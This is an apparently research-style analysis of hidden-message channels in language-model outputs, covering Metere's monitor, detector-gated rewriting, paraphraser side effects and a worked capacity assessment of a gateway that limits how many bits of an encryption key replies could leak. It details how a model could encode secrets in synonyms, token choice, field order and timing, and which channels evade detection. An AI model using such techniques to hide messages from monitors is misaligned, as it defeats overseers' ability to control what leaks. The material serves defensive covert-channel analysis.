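Metere's monitor, built by Metere's company Enclawed, combines many defences. Its fixed rules remove invisible characters, replace lookalike letters, standardise spacing and punctuation, and reduce synonyms, contractions and passive sentences to one form each. Other parts filter images and sound. Metere wrote 15 encoders with matching decoders and measured how much information survived, using the Miller-Madow correction. With every defence active, Metere measured zero for 14 encoders. The fifteenth used image brightness, which the monitor only limits.

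The default settings protect much less. They block five of the nine text channels for which Metere lists separate results and let the other four through in full. The paper reports an average reduction of 60.2% over eleven channels, although the nine listed results average 55.6%. Neither average describes the risk well, because a sender can use one of the open channels without any loss. The monitor flagged every message on those four channels, but by default it only records such findings. Metere chose these settings so that a new installation would not damage legitimate messages.

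The zero results also come from small tests. Metere ran 20 trials for each text channel and 40 for each of four encoders that used word choice and grammar. If a defence failed on one message in a hundred, 20 trials would miss it 82% of the time. Because the wording rules removed every hidden bit, those four encoders evidently used only choices that the rules cover. No encoder used the digits of ordinary numbers.

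Metere's image tests show that a result can depend heavily on the encoder. With 128 levels for each colour, the filter reduced one encoder's accuracy to 50%, which would count as a closed channel, but a second encoder, adapted to the defence, still delivered every bit. Metere therefore chose 64 levels, which defeated both encoders, and acknowledges that further adaptation would get past that setting too.

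The monitor also has an optional paraphrasing model, which Metere left out of the measurements because its output varies and it needs a live model. Metere argues that the paraphraser must be stronger than the fixed rules for wording because it regenerates the whole text. The loan summaries are a reason to doubt this, because a paraphraser there left in heading styles and word choices that a fixed rule could have removed. Metere treats the paraphraser and the rules as alternatives and recommends running at most one, but using both would combine the paraphraser's broader coverage with the rules' reliability.

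### A detector in front of the rewriter

Rewriting every output is expensive, so a company might rewrite only those that a detector flags. *STEGOGUARD-LM* measured how much less protection this gives. Dimgba and Williams had two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, write 160 ordinary replies. They then hid messages in the replies using token choice, synonyms, and invisible characters. All three methods worked on 104 of the replies. A small model, Gemma-2-2B, did the rewriting, and a fixed rule removed the invisible characters.

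The detector combined 17 measurements, most of them based on the probabilities two other models assigned to the text. A separate scanner flagged any invisible character. Dimgba and Williams tried a loose setting, which balanced missed messages against false alarms, and a strict one, meant to flag only 1% of ordinary replies.

| | Rewriting always runs | Loose detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|---|
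| Token-choice messages stopped | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonym messages stopped | 103 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible-character messages stopped | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Ordinary replies changed | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriter was equally capable in all three columns. If a detector flags a share d of the hidden messages and the rewriter stops a share r of those it receives, the system stops d × r of them. With the strict detector, d was about 1% for messages hidden with synonyms, so even a perfect rewriter could have stopped only about 1% of them. The strict detector flagged these messages no more often than ordinary replies, so its flags did not help identify them.

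The detector scored 0.90 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it was much weaker on one type of hidden message than that score suggests. It scored 0.99 on messages hidden in token choices but only 0.73 on those hidden in synonyms, which changed just a few words in each reply.

Rewriting only the replies that a detector flags loses most of the protection when hidden messages resemble ordinary text and the company tolerates few false alarms. If a sender matches the model's normal distribution exactly, a detector that flags 1% of ordinary replies will also flag only 1% of the hidden messages. The trained encoder in the ICML paper came fairly close to matching it, and a classifier that saw only the encoder's text scored 0.62. A classifier that also saw the model's scores for every possible token separated altered from ordinary output perfectly, but only a company with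 access to those scores could use this method.

Detection works well where a precise rule defines the suspicious feature. The scanner caught every message hidden in invisible characters because any such character triggered it, but the same system missed almost every message hidden in synonym choices. An average over channels would again be misleading, because the sender can choose the channel where detection is weakest.

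Dimgba and Williams tested this with 48 replies over four rounds, using a detector close to the loose setting. A sender who repeated the same attempt delivered 10 bits every round. A sender who could switch to the other linguistic channel after a failure delivered 19 bits a round from the second round on. The difference came from only six replies and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

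Randomizing the rewriter's choices did not help. Synonym messages survived 10 of 312 random rewrites, compared with 1 of 104 when the rewriter always chose its most probable wording. Seven of the 104 messages survived at least one of three random attempts, so a system that lets a sender resubmit the same message could leak more than one that allows a single attempt.

In these results, "stopped" means only that the decoder failed to recover the complete message. The synonym messages were one to four bits long, and a receiver would guess a one-bit message correctly half the time. With longer messages, complete recovery can almost always fail even though most of the information arrives. If 10% of bits arrive wrong, a 64-bit message arrives without error only about once in 850 attempts, but it still delivers about 34 bits of information. Dimgba and Williams make the same distinction and do not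 present their results as a measurement of capacity.

### Accuracy, style and delay

The aggressive paraphraser that disrupted most of the encodings in the loan summaries also changed some of the facts. A language model compared 600 summaries with their paraphrases and judged that the gentle paraphraser had preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. One paraphrase changed yearly expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount, and another changed "12 years" to "a decade and a half".

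These errors affected decisions. Anwar and colleagues had a model judge 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden signal, before and after aggressive paraphrasing. Correct rejections fell from 67% to 59%, while correct acceptances rose from 71% to 74%. The paraphraser had described high expenses and other warning signs more vaguely, so more applicants looked creditworthy.

A company can prevent a paraphraser from changing numbers by having ordinary code remove them before paraphrasing and restore them afterwards. The paraphraser then can't disrupt any information hidden in the digits, so the numbers need the rounding rules described earlier. Any information hidden in quotations, legal wording or program code also survives if the paraphraser leaves that text unchanged.

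Aggressive rewriting also replaces the writer's style. Between 68% and 84% of the two-word sequences in the aggressive paraphrases were new, compared with 27% to 54% in the gentle ones. Dimgba and Williams scored similarity in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. Ordinary replies averaged 0.99, but most of those were unchanged, and the rewritten ones averaged 0.96. The same model did the rewriting and calculated the scores, and no people rated the results.

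Neither Metere nor Dimgba and Williams measured how long paraphrasing takes. A paraphraser that writes 50 tokens a second would add about 6 seconds to a 300-token answer, and the user could not see the answer while the first model was writing it. Paraphrasing one sentence at a time would shorten the wait but preserve the sentence order, which can carry information. Applying fixed rules takes almost no time by comparison.

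A paraphrasing model can also fail in ways that a fixed rule cannot. It might follow instructions contained in the text instead of rewriting it. Metere's monitor instructs the model to treat the text purely as data, but Metere acknowledges that this is no guarantee. If the model is unavailable, the monitor lets messages through without paraphrasing them, which keeps the service running but removes the protection. A company that relies on paraphrasing to protect a secret would have to hold its messages back until the model works again.

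## A worked assessment of one system from start to finish

A real system's replies usually combine several kinds of output, and an assessor has to put a limit on each before stating a total. In this imaginary example, a software company has a model review its configuration files, all of which contain the same 256-bit encryption key. An outside contractor requests 1,000 reviews a day. The contractor may read everything in the replies but must not learn the key.

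Each reply is a JSON record with six fields. Ordinary code fills in the request number, the date and the software version. The model adds one of four verdicts, a score from 0 to 100 and an explanation of 260 tokens, and it can put the six fields in any order. The assessor assumes that the model encodes the key as efficiently as possible and that the contractor knows the encoding.

### Adding up one reply

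The inventory of what the sender can vary gives five entries. Fixed software already writes the spacing.

| Part of the reply | Assumption | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The model may choose any of the four | log₂ 4 | 2.00 |
| Score | Nobody checks the number | log₂ 101 | 6.66 |
| Field order | Every order is acceptable | log₂ 720 | 9.49 |
| Explanation | 1 bit per token, including the choice of where to stop | 260 × 1 | 260.00 |
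| Release time | Any tenth of a second within one minute | log₂ 600 | 9.23 |
| **Total** | | | **287.4** |

One reply could therefore carry the whole key.

Limits that come from counting options can safely be added, as in the earlier example of the verb and the order of documents, but adding measured leakages takes more care. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives a limit for two channels that depend on the same secret and have independent noise. Written in terms of min-entropy leakage, it is

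L ≤ L₁ + L₂ + log₂ (p_max / p_min),

where p_max and p_min are the probabilities of the likeliest and least likely secrets. All 256-bit keys are equally likely, so the last term is zero and the leakages can simply be added. For an illness that one customer in a hundred has, the last term is log₂ 99 = 6.6 bits, which makes the limit useless for a yes-or-no secret. The limit also fails if the sender coordinates the two channels, as the sender of that letter did.

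### How much depends on one bit per token

The explanation accounts for 90% of the total, and its figure is the least certain. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the "branching factor" of several models, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens. Its base-2 logarithm is the entropy in bits per token. On science and mathematics exam questions, the branching factor was between 1.23 and 1.35, or 0.30 to 0.43 bits. When a model with the usual training to follow instructions and preferences wrote stories, it was about 2.2, or 1.1 bits. Text written by people is less predictable, at about 3.7 bits (2.56 nats) per token according to *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026).

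| Basis for the explanation | Bits per token | Explanation | Whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answers, lowest value | 0.30 | 78 bits | 105 bits |
| Working assumption | 1 | 260 bits | 287 bits |
| Stories | 1.1 | 291 bits | 318 bits |
| Human text | 3.7 | 960 bits | 988 bits |
| Raw ceiling for Llama 3's vocabulary | 17 | 4,420 bits | 4,447 bits |

Only the last row is a maximum; the other rows are averages, which unusual input can raise. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a model's output with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again. Unexpected messages from an agent's environment also raised it, though less in models with more of this training. Someone who can edit a configuration file might therefore be able to make the explanation less predictable. Until the company restricts the explanation, the only firm limit is 4,447 bits per reply.

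### Four constraints

The company now adds a gateway, a separate machine that has no access to the files and sends every reply. The gateway applies four constraints, and the assessor recalculates the channel's capacity after each.

| Constraint | Bits left per reply | Replies needed to leak the key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287.4 | 1 |
| Sort the fields | 277.9 | 1 |
| Round the score to tens | 274.7 | 1 |
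| Have a separate model write the explanation | 14.7 | 18 |
| Fix the length and release time | 5.5 | 47 |

Sorting the fields removes 9.49 bits with no loss to the contractor. Rounding the score leaves 11 possible values, or 3.46 bits, but the contractor loses some precision.

The separate writer receives only the verdict and the rounded score, so its explanation cannot reveal anything more about the files. This removes the explanation's entire contribution to the channel's capacity, whether that was 78 bits or 4,420, and the company no longer has to justify an estimate of entropy. The drawback is that the explanation becomes generic, so the contractor can learn from it what a score of 40 means but not which line of the file caused it.

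A fixed release time removes the remaining 9.23 bits, provided the model always finishes before the deadline. If it misses the deadline, the gateway sends one of the 44 permitted combinations as a default reply. A separate error message would add a forty-fifth outcome and raise the limit from 5.46 to 5.49 bits. Every reply is padded to the same size so that anyone watching the network cannot infer the verdict from the length.

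The gateway also has to control the number of replies. Rinberg and colleagues assume that every outgoing message has a matching request and that unmatched messages cannot leave the data centre. The same rule here stops the model from signalling with extra replies.

A choice among the remaining 4 × 11 = 44 combinations carries log₂ 44 = 5.46 bits. At 1,000 replies a day, 47 replies take about 68 minutes.

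Sorting the fields matters more than it appears to in the table. If the company applied only the other three constraints, each reply would carry 14.95 bits and the key could leak in 18 replies instead of 47. The table obscures this because the explanation carries far more bits than everything else at the point when the company sorts the fields. An assessor should judge a constraint by how much the finished system would leak without it.

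The company could go further and fix the verdict for each score. That would leave 11 combinations, and leaking the key would take about 74 replies. Narrowing the reply further would only delay the leak, since even a single yes-or-no answer per reply would leak the key in 256 replies, or just over six hours.

### A lifetime budget and key rotation

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes Fides, a system that labels data by how much information its type can carry. A yes-or-no value ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then accept a yes-or-no answer from a source whose free text it would reject. These labels could let the verdict through and block the original explanation, but they do not track the total information carried by several values. Two yes-or-no values combined still get the yes-or-no label, although together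 they can carry 2 bits.

The gateway therefore needs a counter for the key. Suppose the company allows replies to reveal at most 128 bits about it. The gateway can then send 23 replies, which carry at most 125.6 bits and leave an attacker with at most one chance in 2¹³⁰ of guessing the key in one try. After that, it has to stop until the company replaces the key. At the current volume, it reaches the limit every 33 minutes, or about 44 times a day.

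Slower rotation fails:

- With a new key every day, the replies can carry 5,459 bits during each key's life, 21 times its length.
- With a new key every hour, up to 42 replies can carry 229 bits. The attacker may then have only about 110 million candidates left, which a computer can quickly test against an intercepted message.

Each new key must also be random. If the company derives its keys from one master secret that is in the files, the budget has to cover the master secret, and changing keys does not reset the budget. Changing keys also does not repair an earlier leak, because an attacker who recorded old messages can still read them with the old key.

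Counting every possible reply assigns the system the full 5.46 bits even if the verdict has nothing to do with the key. In *Answer-Only Disclosure*, Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a finer "leakage ledger" for a different arrangement, in which a small model on the user's device and a large cloud model write an answer together, but only the small model reads the private document. For each token, the ledger records how much the document shifted the probabilities away from a public reference. When the answer's budget runs out, the document stops influencing the answer. Because the budgets of separate answers add up, Yuan and colleagues recommend keeping one ledger per document.

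In the paper's tests, a tight budget sharply reduced accuracy. On school mathematics problems with the numbers hidden from the cloud model, the smaller of two local models solved 41% alone. With the cloud model's help and no budget, it solved 83%, at an average charge of 72 nats (104 bits) per answer. With a budget of 16 nats (23 bits), the pair solved only 2%, the same as the cloud model without the numbers.

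### Keeping the key out of the input

A review of configuration files probably doesn't need the key. Ordinary code can replace it with a fixed placeholder before the model reads the file. The model's replies then reveal 0 bits about the key, however many the contractor receives, so the budget and the rotation schedule are no longer necessary for this channel.

Telling the model to ignore the key does not have the same effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Qwen3-8B as it began to write lists of unrelated numbers. The best classifier identified the first digit of the PIN in the model's instructions 97.8% of the time.

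The placeholder must replace every copy of the key in full. Keeping the last four hexadecimal digits leaves 16 bits of the key in the input, and a search for the key in one format can miss a copy in another. If the review must confirm that the key is long enough, ordinary code can check the length and pass the model a "yes" or "no". Repeating that answer in 1,000 replies reveals no more than giving it once, because the model does not choose it.

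In one of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons, the cloud model wrote a program for each mathematics problem without being given the numbers, and the user's device ran it on the real numbers. This disclosed nothing about the numbers to the cloud and solved 69% of the problems, compared with 92% for uploading the full problems.

Removing the key doesn't protect other data in the files. If they also contain customers' addresses, the original reply can still carry up to 4,447 bits about those addresses, so the company may want to keep the four constraints. An intruder on the model's server could also still send out the key in the replies if the server stores it elsewhere.

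### Writing the claim

Gligor's 1993 guide gives three responses to a known channel: eliminate it by changing the design, limit its rate, or audit its use to deter people from exploiting it. If the key has to stay in the files, the company uses all three:

- It eliminates the channels in field order, the explanation, length and release time.
- It limits the verdict and score to 5.46 bits per reply and 23 replies per key.
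- It audits the number of replies for each key, late reviews and the pattern of verdicts and scores.

Auditing is the weakest of these. Gligor points out that auditors generally cannot tell from logs what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first. A sender who imitates the usual mix of verdicts also would not stand out. The log is most dependable for checking that the gateway kept to the budget.

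The claim takes its structure from control SC-31 in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security catalogue, which has two basic parts and three optional enhancements. CSF Tools' *SC-31* shows that none of the catalogue's baselines includes the control, so an organisation has to choose to add it. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper on adapting the catalogue to AI systems.

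| Part of SC-31 | Entry for this system |
|---|---|
| Identify potential covert channels | Verdict, score, field order, explanation, length, release time, missing or extra replies |
| Estimate their maximum bandwidth | 4,447 bits per reply before the constraints, 5.46 after |
| Enhancement 1: test whether some are exploitable | Put known random keys in test files and try to recover them from the replies |
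| Enhancement 2: reduce the maximum to a chosen value | 5.46 bits per reply and 126 bits per key |
| Enhancement 3: measure bandwidth in operation | Actual release times as the contractor sees them, and replies sent per key |

The second enhancement leaves the value to the organisation. Its guidance, which myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth* reproduces, is that eliminating covert channels completely is usually impossible without significant performance impacts. SC-31 refers to bandwidth, which is a rate, so the company has to add the total per key itself. Gligor also recommends an analysis that independent evaluators can repeat, which means recording the assumptions along with the result. The claim could read:

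Each reply reveals at most 5.46 bits about the files, because the gateway sends one of 44 combinations of verdict and score in a fixed format at a fixed time. It sends at most 23 replies for each key, counting all recipients. Together, the replies reveal at most 126 bits about the key, which leaves at most one chance in 2¹³⁰ of guessing it in one try. The claim assumes that the gateway and the writer model run on separate machines with no access to the files, and that each new key is random. It does not cover other secrets in the files or an intruder who controls the gateway.

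### A checklist of failed claims

- **An unlisted channel.** Yuan and colleagues hid a six-digit code in documents and tested a common way to speed up writing, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The code never appeared in an answer, but in 5 of 48 sessions the small model sent all six digits to the cloud in rejected drafts. Extra detail in a reply is another example. In *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), revealing a model's reasoning or its token scores increased leakage by about 0.5 bits per query. That figure is a measurement, and a sender who controlled those outputs could hide more in them.

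- **An average presented as a maximum.** A choice among 44 replies carries 5.46 bits and raises the chance of guessing a random six-digit code to at most 44 in a million. Yuan and colleagues' budget of 4 nats is only slightly larger, at 5.8 bits, but allows a 34% chance. Their standard ledger limits an average, so the system could reveal the entire code about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. They acknowledge this and offer a stricter version that makes the answers less useful.

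- **A rate where a total matters.** The finished system's 5,459 bits a day average 0.063 bits per second. Gligor summarises the Orange Book's advice for channels below 0.1 bits per second as a "don't care" policy. Without the budget, the key would be gone in 68 minutes.

- **A tested encoder presented as a proof.** Bhardwaj and colleagues added random noise to the model's scores for digits, and exact recovery fell from four PINs out of six to none. Zero successes in six trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 39%, and a different receiver might do better. Yuan and colleagues handle a similar result more carefully. With a budget of 16 nats their system never wrote the six-digit code, but the code contains only 13.8 nats, so they call the zero an observation and not a guarantee.

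- **An untrusted checker.** If the gateway runs on the same server as the model, an intruder there can restore every channel that the company closed. A gateway that reads the files to verify the verdict could also leak the key itself.
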